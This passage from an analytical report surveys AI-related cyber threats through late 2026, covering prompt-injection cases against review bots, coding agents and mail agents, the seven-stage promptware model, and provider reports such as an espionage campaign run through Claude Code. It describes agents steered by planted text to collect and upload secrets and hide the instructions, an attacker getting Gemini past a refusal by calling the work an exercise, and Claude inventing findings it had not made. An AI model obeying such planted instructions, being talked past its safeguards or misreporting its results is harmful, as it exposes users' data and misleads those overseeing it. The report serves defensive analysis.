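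The first incident targeted Ambient Code's platform, where a Claude-based reviewer checked contributions from outsiders. According to Pillar Security, the attacker replaced the reviewer's configuration file with hostile instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, detected the change and refused to follow the instructions within 82 seconds. Pillar Security calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack at the moment of execution. Orca Security's timeline lists seven attacks, and only this one used prompt injection. The successful attacks exploited familiar mistakes in automated build jobs, such as running strangers' code with too many permissions.

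This single refusal does not show that Claude resists injection. The bot at Cline was also built on Claude and, if the reconstruction of that attack is right, followed instructions in a stranger's text only weeks earlier. The two cases differed in wording, permissions and perhaps model version. An attacker who fails once can try again elsewhere with little effort.

The second target was the AI agents on programmers' own computers. Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for finding security flaws, was among the compromised projects. The attacker stole the credentials for publishing Trivy's code-editor add-on and released a malicious version. This version started whichever coding agents it found, with their permission checks relaxed, and gave them a false reason to collect keys and other secrets. Pillar Security lists five agents that the add-on tried to use, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI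 and Google.

This repeats the method of the Nx attack, but the public evidence shows only an attempt. Robert, a blogger who noticed the damage to Trivy's repository, explains that a later version of the add-on contained instructions for agents to write up their findings and upload them to a GitHub repository with a particular name. The add-on was available for about 34 hours, until a former Aqua employee revoked the publishing token. Robert found no public repository of that name. The agents may have refused, or few people may have installed the add-on. He would also have missed a repository that was private or deleted.

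### Text aimed at AI-based defences

The reviewer at Ambient Code was a kind of defence, because its job was to catch bad contributions. Other attackers have addressed text to AI systems that screen advertisements, inspect software or filter mail. The "military glasses" scam page was written for an ad checker, and Google's account of the third quarter of 2026 included malicious software packages with text for AI security scanners. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described malware containing a prompt meant to make any AI analysing the malware declare it harmless. The prompt failed on the models Check Point tried.

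If a filter only labels files as safe or dangerous, a successful injection produces a wrong label, and other layers of security may still catch the file. If a mail agent can also search and send mail, the attacker can try to use it to steal data.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by a company that sells email security, describes an attempt to attack such an agent. A criminal tool had produced a PDF that looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but contained instructions for a scanning agent to send out spreadsheets. The file contained no malicious code for antivirus products to find, and none of those on VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many scanners at once, flagged it. Proofpoint considers it debatable whether an agent would act on text in the part of the file that held the instructions.

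Successful injections against AI-based defences would be particularly hard to spot. The only sign might be a malicious file that passed inspection, and scanners miss files for many other reasons. To confirm that an injection had worked, investigators would have to keep the file, find the injected text and show that the scanner's verdict changes when they remove it.

### Flaws that researchers found first

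Researchers have broken into far more AI products than criminals are known to have. EchoLeak is the standard example. In 2025, the security company Aim Security showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents, leak internal information. The attack worked when Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an unrelated question, even if the victim never opened it or clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

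Researchers regularly report similar findings. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that made it possible to extract company data just by sharing a document or a calendar invitation. In another case, researchers extracted customer records from a Salesforce agent using an expired web address that they bought for $5 and that the system still trusted. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

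These demonstrations show that products in daily use were vulnerable. The absence of known abuse is limited reassurance, because the vendor may not have kept records that would show it.

Brodt and colleagues argue that the term "prompt injection" has become too narrow for what such attacks can now do. They propose "promptware", meaning prompts engineered to behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

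1. Initial access, when the planted text enters the material that the model is reading.
2. Privilege escalation, which here means jailbreaking the model.
3. Reconnaissance, when the text has the model find out which files and tools are within reach.
4. Persistence, when the instructions survive the session, for instance in the assistant's long-term memory or in a stored email that it will read again.
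5. Command and control, when the assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other users, agents or programs.
7. Actions on objective, such as stealing data, moving money or running code.

In a prompt injection attack, reconnaissance can start only after the injected text is inside the system, whereas a human intruder can start it before getting in. Most attackers also skip some stages. Self-copying prompts illustrate the later stages. Morris II, which researchers built in 2024, was an email that caused AI mail assistants to copy its instructions into the messages they sent, so that each infected assistant could infect others.

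Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 "incidents and studies" from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 went through four or more stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did. That makes 22, though the paper's abstract gives the total as at least 21. No case went through more than five stages, and only two included command and control through the prompt itself.

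The paper presents the rising number of stages as the evolution of an attack. Its cases show that the threat is more than theoretical, because the tests worked on real products, but they are much weaker evidence about attackers. The paper doesn't say how many of its 36 cases were tests, but a case-by-case count gives 35, all by researchers or journalists. The rise therefore reflects what researchers chose to try and what vendors had begun to let their assistants do.

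The exception is Freysa, which Brodt and colleagues describe as the first real-world financial impact of promptware. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent to transfer $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. But Freysa was a game in which players paid for each message they sent to an agent instructed never to release the prize money, and the winner was whoever got it to do so. The injection succeeded, but the list still contains no attack on an unsuspecting victim. It also leaves out Amazon Q and Nx, the two best-known real attacks of 2025.

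Counting stages can also understate how dangerous an attack is. Brodt and colleagues point out that once injected text gets a system to run ordinary code, the attacker can continue with ordinary malware, having used the model only as the entry point. The Cline incident, which happened too late for the paper to cover, fits that description. The model was involved only briefly, but the incident did more confirmed harm than most of the five-stage demonstrations.

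### Injection tools for sale

Criminals are at least interested in prompt injection. Proofpoint found advertisements on closed underground forums for tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar tool is the most obviously attractive to attackers because some mail programs add invitations to the recipient's calendar automatically. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings might then read the hidden instructions even if the recipient hasn't accepted the invitation.

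Proofpoint printed samples of the output, so at least some of the advertised tools exist. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work, since people who sell to criminals exaggerate too. Proofpoint calls the methods "still experimental" and had not seen hidden instructions in email used regularly or on a large scale. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article updated in November, likewise notes that the research had not established wide exploitation.

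On the four-grade scale, most of this is preparation for an attempt. But someone who buys a generator doesn't need to understand how models read text, so if one of these tools works reliably, many more people will be able to use it.

### Why the top-ranked risk has few recorded incidents

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP acknowledged prompt injection would not have made the top ten if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone.

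A rare event can deserve first place in a ranking of risks if it would do enough damage, and the demonstrations give practitioners good reason to worry. But the gap between practitioners' opinion and the incident records still needs explaining, particularly since the two match closely for the second-ranked risk, disclosure of sensitive information.

OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so few clean attacks reach a public database and the count understates the danger. The refusal at Ambient Code is an example of a blocked attack, and most companies would never publish such an event. But this argument can justify the ranking whatever the count is, because OWASP could take a high count as evidence of danger and a low one as evidence of hard work by defenders. To support its explanation, OWASP would need counts of blocked attempts from those teams.

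A simpler possibility is that attacks are rare. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. A fraudulent email can fool anyone with an inbox, but an injected one works only if the recipient uses an AI assistant that reads the message, obeys it, and has access to something worth stealing. This explanation is more credible because it runs against Proofpoint's commercial interest. Proofpoint does expect more attacks as companies install more agents.

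The other possibility is that attacks happen but nobody recognises or reports them. Cline was discovered because a wrong version appeared in a public registry, and Nx because stolen passwords appeared on open web pages. An assistant that sends out one employee's files would leave no such trace. It uses the employee's own permissions, and its activity can look like ordinary work. The sample invitation that Proofpoint examined included a command for the agent to delete the instructions afterwards. Underhill advises companies to record both the content an agent reads and the tools it then uses. Without a record of the content, an investigator may see that files left the company but not why.

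The way incidents are classified lowers the count of prompt injections further. Someone compiling statistics from an official notice about Cline that mentions a misused publishing token could reasonably file the case under stolen credentials or supply-chain attacks, without recording prompt injection at all. Misinformation is among the most frequent risks in OWASP's incident data, although practitioners rank it only seventh. Any user can notice and report a false answer, but recognising an injection takes an investigation.

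Serious attacks are probably both rare and poorly detected, but poor detection mainly hides the successful ones. Attempts are easier to see because the planted text has to sit somewhere a scanner can read it, and companies that inspect large volumes of email and web pages have found few serious attempts. Their searches miss unfamiliar wording, but a large criminal campaign would be hard to overlook entirely. Rarity is therefore the better explanation for the low numbers so far. This conclusion is least certain for private assistants with access to a company's mail and documents, such as the one EchoLeak affected, because only the company and its vendor are in a position to notice an attack.

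## What AI companies see in their own account records

When an attacker asks a commercial AI model for help, the request and the answer pass through the provider's computers. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published findings from the resulting records, though they choose which cases to publish.

### How a provider finds misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how a team at the company handles misuse of Claude. The team detects worrying activity, investigates it, works out who is responsible where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, and uses what it has learned to improve the company's defences. Its leads come from automated tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, outside partners and public sources.

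Automated detection relies partly on classifiers, programs that judge whether a request or an answer falls into a forbidden category. Their main difficulty is that attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. In November 2025, Google described a China-linked attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses on a computer the attacker had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the attacker presented the work as a harmless exercise and got useful help. Google noted that the same requests would have been innocent coming from someone really doing such an exercise.

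A provider that refused all such requests would shut out students and professional defenders. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's compromise. On its most capable models, the company blocks some activity outright, such as developing ransomware, and sends riskier work that could help attackers or defenders through a programme that verifies defenders.

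Because the wording of a request is weak evidence of intent, investigators also look at who sent it. Attackers sometimes reveal themselves in their requests. An Iranian state-sponsored group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

In other cases, investigators match conversations with attacks they observe elsewhere. In February 2026, Google reported that an unidentified group had used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account details, and had soon afterwards sent fraudulent emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Because the targets matched, the research very likely served the attack. The link was weaker in a second case, in which a China-based group compiled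 information on individuals in Pakistan and soon included similar targets in a campaign. Google saw no direct targeting as a result of that research.

Once investigators are confident enough, the provider disables the accounts. It may also pass technical details to governments and other companies so they can look for the same attacker in their own systems. A banned attacker can try to open another account.

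### Google's judgment from November 2025 to November 2026

Google's threat-intelligence group has published the most regular series of reports on the subject. In January 2025, it found that attackers were using Gemini to work more productively but had not gained new capabilities. Its judgment changed considerably over the next two years.

| Issue | Google's judgment | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
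| November 2025 | Attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and deployed malware that consults a model while running | Some of the malware was experimental |
| February 2026 | Models had become essential to state-backed groups for research, choosing targets and writing fraudulent messages | No group had achieved "breakthrough capabilities" |
| May 2026 | Attackers were moving to "industrial-scale" use | Most requests still concerned research and troubleshooting |
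| September 2026 | Agents were coordinating established tools with much less human help | Google had seen no fully automatic discovery and use of zero-days against real targets |
| November 2026 | "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" | Attackers mostly used known flaws, and some AI-written exploits failed |

The judgments did not become steadily more alarming. In November 2025, Google announced a "new operational phase", but three months later it said nothing had fundamentally altered the threat. The statements are compatible, because the first describes what attackers were trying and the second how much difference it made.

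The clearest change in the series is in the reported use of AI agents. In February 2026, Google noted that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly interested in agents, but it had not yet seen evidence of their use in the wild. By May, it had analysed a suspected China-linked attacker who used agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. The agents could choose between scanning tools and check whether suspected vulnerabilities were real.

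SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), reporting on the September issue, described a criminal group that planned, built and launched a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. CyberInsider reported a less successful attempt, in which a China-linked espionage group tried to design an agent that could examine a target and decide what to do next, but never finished building the framework. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google thought the trend was still developing gradually.

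Google's language became stronger within weeks. On 30 October, its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered advice against "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". On 16 November, Google published its full report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. A shorter Google announcement declared a new era in its headline, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

Google's main qualification in September was that it had not seen attackers automate the whole process of finding and exploiting zero-days. That qualification still holds after the November report, because the system at the centre of that report, exploit_agent, worked on n-days.

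Mancini reported that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google also said that no human was involved in building the exploits. These statements can both be true if a person sets up the system and chooses its purpose, and the software then builds the exploits by itself. "Autonomous" does not mean that a program decided by itself to attack someone.

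The November judgment also rests on evidence other than account records. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Matthews reported that the company did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, described both state-linked and criminal groups adopting multi-agent frameworks. These reports are good evidence that attackers are doing things in late 2026 that Google had not seen at the start of the year. They don't establish how common these activities are, because they rely on selected cases and don't regularly count the accounts or groups involved.

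### State-linked groups and vulnerability research

Provider records are especially useful for studying how attackers look for software flaws. Google labels established groups with APT ("advanced persistent threat") and a number. It uses UNC ("uncategorised") for sets of activity it has not yet assigned to a known group.

In February 2026, Google reported that several China-based groups had used Gemini. APT31 tried to automate vulnerability analysis and had Gemini produce testing plans for specific US targets. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, and tried to build an AI tool for inspecting other people's programs. Gemini refused the group's requests for capabilities that broke Google's rules. APT41 used it for more ordinary work, such as translating code and understanding the instructions for publicly available tools.

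By May, the methods had become more specialised. According to Google, UNC2814 asked Gemini to act as a security expert and look for flaws in the software of routers and other devices. Google also reported that other attackers had experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which a Chinese platform had gathered between 2010 and 2016. With such examples, a model can imitate how experienced researchers read code and may notice logic errors it would otherwise miss. Google did not say how many new flaws these attackers found, if any.

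The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities one after another and check whether published demonstration exploits worked. Google concluded that this gave the group a stronger collection of exploits than it could practically manage without AI.

APT45's activity is worrying despite being repetitive. Many published exploits are unreliable, and skilled people need a lot of time to find the useful ones. If a model can do even part of this sorting, a group can prepare for many more kinds of unpatched system. The prompts are evidence of preparation, but Google did not connect them to a particular intrusion, and a model can be wrong about whether an exploit works. Some attackers seem to be aware of this problem, since Google also saw them experimenting with agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems. Google took this as a sign that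 they wanted to make exploits more reliable before using them.

### The trade in disguised access

Attackers who want the best commercial models have to get around bans, usage limits and bills. In May 2026, Google described a growing collection of tools and services for this purpose. Some register accounts automatically and get past the checks that a customer is a real person. Others pool accounts at several AI companies behind a single relay, so each company sees only part of a user's activity and may attribute it to the wrong person.

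UNC6201, a China-linked group, tried to use a publicly available program that opens premium accounts and cancels them immediately. UNC5673, another China-linked group, which has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to combine accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Many of these tools also have legitimate uses, such as giving a programmer one interface for several models. Google suggests that providers look for network patterns typical of relays, which may work better than judging each account separately.

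A case outside ordinary hacking suggests how large account misuse can get. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said the companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might also reach, so an attacker who spreads work this thinly is hard to spot from the volume of any one account.

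Criminals also resell access to AI models. In February 2026, Google reported on an underground service called Xanthorox, whose sellers advertised it as an independent model although it relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Buyers of such a service may not know which company's model they are using, and that company may see only the reseller's account, with nothing that identifies the buyers.

Other resellers steal the access they sell. In a case that Microsoft took to court in the United States, a network it calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on Microsoft's cloud service and sold the access. Microsoft said in 2025 that the buyers had used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Google's November 2026 report described thieves who broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI systems there at the companies' expense. According to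 Matthews, some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million in total. These losses are well established even if nobody knows what the buyers did with the models. A stolen account also misleads the provider, because it belongs to a real business with a payment history.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case from a provider's records. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. It judged with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

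They did this by connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing software. Guru and colleagues, who all work for Anthropic, describe Claude as an autonomous operator that ran commands, examined the results and decided what to do next. Its work covered reconnaissance, exploitation, movement between machines and the removal of data.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. That share is hard to interpret. Conventional scanners also perform thousands of steps without supervision, so Claude may have done most of the steps but a much smaller share of the difficult work. People chose the targets, built the system around Claude and approved its most important moves.

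Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. When an agent carries out an attack, the victim's responses come back through the model, so a provider can see much more of the intrusion than it could when attackers copied advice from a chatbot. But if the agent reports a success that never happened, the provider's records may contain the same mistake, so investigators have to confirm the result from the actual responses of the victim's systems or with the victim.

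Security researchers criticised Anthropic for releasing little that outsiders could check. The report named no victims and contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders use to search their own networks. AI CERTs, a company that sells training certificates, also reported that some researchers urged caution because independent validation was limited. Anthropic first wrote that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, an implausible rate for a language model. Within days, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

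The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the campaign doubtful. Victims of espionage often insist on secrecy, and Anthropic had little to gain from inventing an attack that used its own product. Outsiders can reasonably treat the 80 to 90% figure as the company's estimate. Anthropic later became more forthcoming. Its September 2026 report supplied indicators of compromise for each case, according to Maier's *AI in the Crosshairs* (2026).

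Anthropic warned that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now carry out large attacks of this kind, the trade publication MSSP Alert reported. The campaign is weak evidence for that prediction, since Anthropic described the attackers as a capable state-sponsored group, and the company's later analysis of banned accounts is more relevant.

### What 832 banned accounts asked for

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published the most detailed statistics on attackers' use of a single company's models. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to methods in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 methods, covering all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

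| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers therefore used Claude for preparation. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network they had already entered. Relatively few used it for some other common parts of real intrusions, such as attacking the systems that manage a company's user accounts. Attackers either still preferred to do such work themselves or used other tools that Anthropic could not see.

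Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous work without having to become more skilled.

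The rise is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that better detection could have contributed. They also selected accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, and these may not represent all the accounts Anthropic banned. A modest increase in many scores can move a lot of accounts from low to medium. The underlying activity changed less. Searching for user accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. The median account used 16 methods in both halves of the year.

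Accounts that used Claude to move between machines had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The researchers call this movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker, but they also say that the score gives such activities the most weight, so the finding is partly a result of the scoring. It is still useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first.

The score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Someone who uses Claude to build working malware can score highly even if there is no sign of a victim. Guru and colleagues chose this design because a provider wants to notice danger before anyone is harmed. A rising average therefore can't show that more people were harmed.

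The comparison with GTG-1002 is more convincing. That group received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 methods, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It differed in its software, which let Claude chain the methods together. Guru and colleagues complained that ATT&CK had no categories for this kind of automation, four months before MITRE added its AI-focused techniques.

### Other reports from AI companies

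Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven subjects include cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. One of the cyber cases is the subject of Paganini's *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (2026). "Secrets" usually means passwords and access keys that programmers have left in their code. Attackers have long searched for them, but few could previously have examined so many apps with any understanding of their contents.

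The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summed up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". It also reported that the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that the more powerful Fable and Mythos classes appeared in only one case, which concerned distillation. That could mean the safeguards on those models worked, attackers had less access to them, or attackers found the other models good enough, which would not be very reassuring.

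OpenAI similarly found in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive capabilities from its models. The company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began public threat reporting in February 2024. These networks were involved in fraud and propaganda as well as hacking, so the total is not a count of cyberattacks.

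Microsoft and OpenAI had worked together on the first of those disclosures. In *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft described five state-linked groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used OpenAI's services, mostly for research, translation and help with code. OpenAI closed their accounts. Microsoft had not yet seen any particularly novel attacks. The collaboration helped because each company had records the other lacked. Microsoft already tracked the groups through its security products, and OpenAI could see what they asked its models.

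The companies broadly agree that AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Their agreement is some evidence for this, since each company has different customers and records. However, the OpenAI and Microsoft findings are older and cover a period before the agent-based attacks that Google reported in late 2026.

### Activity outside a provider's view

A company can learn little from its own account records about how people use another company's models. In February 2026, Google wrote that it had not yet seen evidence of attackers using autonomous agents in the wild, although Anthropic had published its account of GTG-1002 three months earlier. Google was describing its own observations, but a reader could easily have taken the statement as a claim about attackers everywhere.

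Open-weight models leave a larger gap in these records. In June 2025, the Russian state-backed group APT28 used malware against Ukraine that prompted Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, to write commands for collecting documents. Google called it the first malware it had seen querying a language model in live operations. None of the requests went to Gemini, so they could not have appeared in Google's account logs. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, an online service that may have kept a record of the requests. If the attackers had run the model on their own computers, no outside service would have had such a record.

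This gap also makes it difficult to tell whether bans work. A drop in malicious requests to Claude or Gemini might mean that some attackers gave up, or that they moved to a model that no one monitors. The most careful groups have the strongest reasons to move, so the attackers in provider records may be less cautious than average. TEMP.Zagros, which revealed its own server address to Gemini, is an extreme example.

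Even a complete conversation doesn't show whether the answer helped the attacker, who might never use it, might find that it doesn't work, or might already have known it. Google can also draw on Mandiant's breach investigations, and it said in February that it was finding more direct and indirect links between misuse of Gemini and real operations. But it usually reports what a group asked for and whether it disabled the accounts, without estimating how much the answers helped.

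### The publishers' interests

AI companies sell protection, and they also have an interest in looking vigilant, which publicising the spies and criminals they catch helps them do. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, reflects both interests in its title. In November, Hultquist told defenders to embrace "agentic defense" or risk falling behind, Mancini reported. According to MSSP Alert, Google had also predicted that attackers' use of AI would change from the exception to the norm in 2026, so the company was later assessing events against its own forecast.

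Anthropic's interests are slightly different. It accused commercial rivals of distillation. A report that state-sponsored spies relied on Claude embarrasses the company but also advertises Claude's capabilities. Guru and colleagues advise defenders to use AI with the same sophistication and urgency as attackers, which would benefit a company that sells AI.

Some of the findings deserve more trust because they run against these interests. Google disclosed that Gemini had helped an attacker after first refusing, and Anthropic disclosed that its agent had broken into government systems. Companies can more easily shape claims about the overall direction of the threat, because they choose the cases, the scoring system and the name of each new phase. If they published how many accounts they examined and banned in each period, and their rules for selecting cases, outsiders could check those claims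 without exposing any victim.

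## Malicious code examined for signs of AI authorship

Analysts may have the code a model produced for an attacker even when no AI company has published the conversation. The best-known judgment based on such code concerns the zero-day exploit that Google reported on 11 May 2026. Google inferred AI's role from the exploit itself, a Python script.

### The planned attack

Google described prominent criminals who had joined forces to attack many installations of an administration tool at once. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code sent to a phone) that many services require after a password. The script needs valid login details, but criminals trade stolen passwords in bulk, and the second check exists largely to make those passwords useless.

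Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker fixed it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with successful use, so some of the planned attacks might have failed even without the fix.

Google did not name the tool, the flaw or the criminal group, or say how it found the exploit, according to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*. John Hultquist of Google said only that the group had a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation. Google has named no victims. It had good reason for secrecy, since naming the tool could have led other attackers to installations whose owners had not yet updated. But without the script or the flaw's CVE number, outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

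### A flaw that causes no crash

Programmers have two main kinds of automated tools for finding security flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. A static analyser reads the code without running it and looks for dangerous patterns, such as user input reaching a database unchecked. Both work because some signs of danger look much the same in every program.

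The flaw in the administration tool, a fixed exception based on misplaced trust, gave no such sign. Google has not published the details, but the problem is like that of a hotel where the night porter asks everyone for a key card and a passport, except people who use the staff entrance, which the manager assumed only staff would use. To find the mistake, someone has to understand what the passport check is for and notice that the exception defeats it. Testing the locks won't reveal it, because every lock works.

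A language model can attempt this because it reads a program as text, and names, comments and the surrounding code often show what the programmer intended. Google says the leading models are getting better at this kind of reading but still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large business systems. The administration tool was open source, so anyone could have given its code to a model.

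A model could therefore plausibly have found the flaw. CyberScoop notes that Google's AI agent, Big Sleep, had already found a zero-day in late 2024. But people were finding logic errors by reading code long before language models existed, so the type of flaw is only weak evidence of who or what found it.

### The signs of a model's writing

Google gave examples of the features behind its high confidence. The script contained many tutorial-like docstrings, which are notes that explain what each part of a Python program does. It also had detailed help menus, a tidy component for colouring on-screen text, and textbook-style formatting. It gave the flaw a severity score that the model had apparently invented.

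The invented score is the most persuasive sign. CVSS is a standard scale that rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10, and the scores usually appear in public vulnerability records. This flaw had no public record, and an exploit works the same with or without a score. Language models often add plausible but false details that resemble those found in similar text in their training data. A criminal could have made up the score to impress a partner or buyer, but that seems less likely.

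The formatting is weaker evidence. Models learned this style from people, and teachers and careful programmers still use it. The signs also tend to occur together, because someone who writes thorough comments is more likely to write thorough help menus. Treating each sign as independent would therefore overstate the evidence for AI authorship.

Some news coverage was more definite than Google. CyberScoop wrote in a subheading that the traces "proved" AI was heavily involved, and SiliconANGLE called the exploit the first confirmed case of its kind. Google wrote only that it believed criminals had developed the exploit with AI. Google may have unpublished evidence. It told CyberScoop it was confident the model was neither Gemini nor Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and it would be useful to know how it ruled out a competitor's product.

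### What the style can establish

Reports about the exploit can easily run together three claims:

- An AI model wrote the script.
- An AI model found the flaw.
- An AI model did both without human help.

Google's public statements differ on whether a model found the flaw. Its report expressed high confidence that the group had used AI "to support the discovery and weaponization" of the vulnerability. CyberScoop, after interviewing Hultquist, wrote that Google was fairly confident the group had used AI in a meaningful way throughout, but had "yet to determine" whether AI had discovered the flaw. The two statements are compatible if "support" means that a model helped a person who was already looking in the right place. Even so, someone who read only the report would probably think the question was more settled than it is.

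A short calculation shows why the style of the script can't settle it. Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change the odds of a claim:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The evidence here is the tutorial-like style, including the invented score. All the percentages in the table are illustrative, not measured from real scripts. The second row assumes that AI wrote the script and compares the case where AI also found the flaw with the case where a person found it and then asked a model to write the code.

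| Claim | Probability before | Chance of the style if true | Chance of the style if false | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the script | 50% | 60% | 1% | 98% |
| AI found the flaw | 30% | 60% | 55% | 32% |

In the first row, the style is 60 times as likely in a script written by a model as in one written by a person, so even odds become 60 to 1. A sceptic who began with a 10% probability of model authorship would still reach 87%. In the second row, a model wrote the script in either case, so the comments and the invented score would look much the same whoever had found the flaw. The two chances are therefore almost equal, and the probability hardly changes.

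The first result depends heavily on how rarely people write scripts in this style. If 10% of human-written scripts shared it, the sceptic would end up only 40% confident that AI wrote the script. Google has not published that rate. The invented score makes a low rate more believable than the comments and formatting alone would.

Evidence other than style could do more to show who found the flaw. If logic errors of this kind were twice as common among AI's discoveries as among people's, the 32% probability that AI found the flaw would rise to 48%. That is a larger change than the style produced, but it is still not enough to settle who found it. The attackers' conversation with the model or their dated working notes would be far better evidence.

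*The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, takes a firmer view. It argues that the model did discovery work that used to require a competent human auditor, and that the operation broke down when the criminals turned the discovery into a weapon, because their exploit still looked like a tutorial. However, Google told CyberScoop it did not know whether the model had done the discovery work. The exploit's resemblance to a tutorial also doesn't show that it failed, since comments don't affect whether a script works. The implementation errors that SiliconANGLE reported are a better reason to think the criminals had trouble building the exploit.

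Outsiders can conclude with confidence only that a model wrote much or all of the script. People planned the campaign, and somebody had to obtain the passwords. Nothing Google has published supports the claim that AI did everything unaided.

### The search for later cases

Hultquist told CyberScoop that the exploit was "probably the tip of the iceberg" and that several other AI-developed zero-days were probably already in use. His guess is reasonable because capable models were widely available, but Google gave no figures to support it.

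The May script remains the main public example of a zero-day that investigators attribute to AI. The best-documented later case, the exploit_agent system that Matthews described in November 2026, started from flaws that developers had already fixed, so it was not a zero-day.

The lack of a second prominent example is only weak evidence that such exploits are rare. Google obtained readable source code with comments, apparently before the main attack. Defenders more often see an exploit's effects, or a version compiled into machine instructions, which normally leaves out the comments. Even when they identify the vulnerability, its CVE entry describes the flaw, not how the attacker found it. Investigators could therefore study an AI-discovered zero-day thoroughly without learning that AI was involved.

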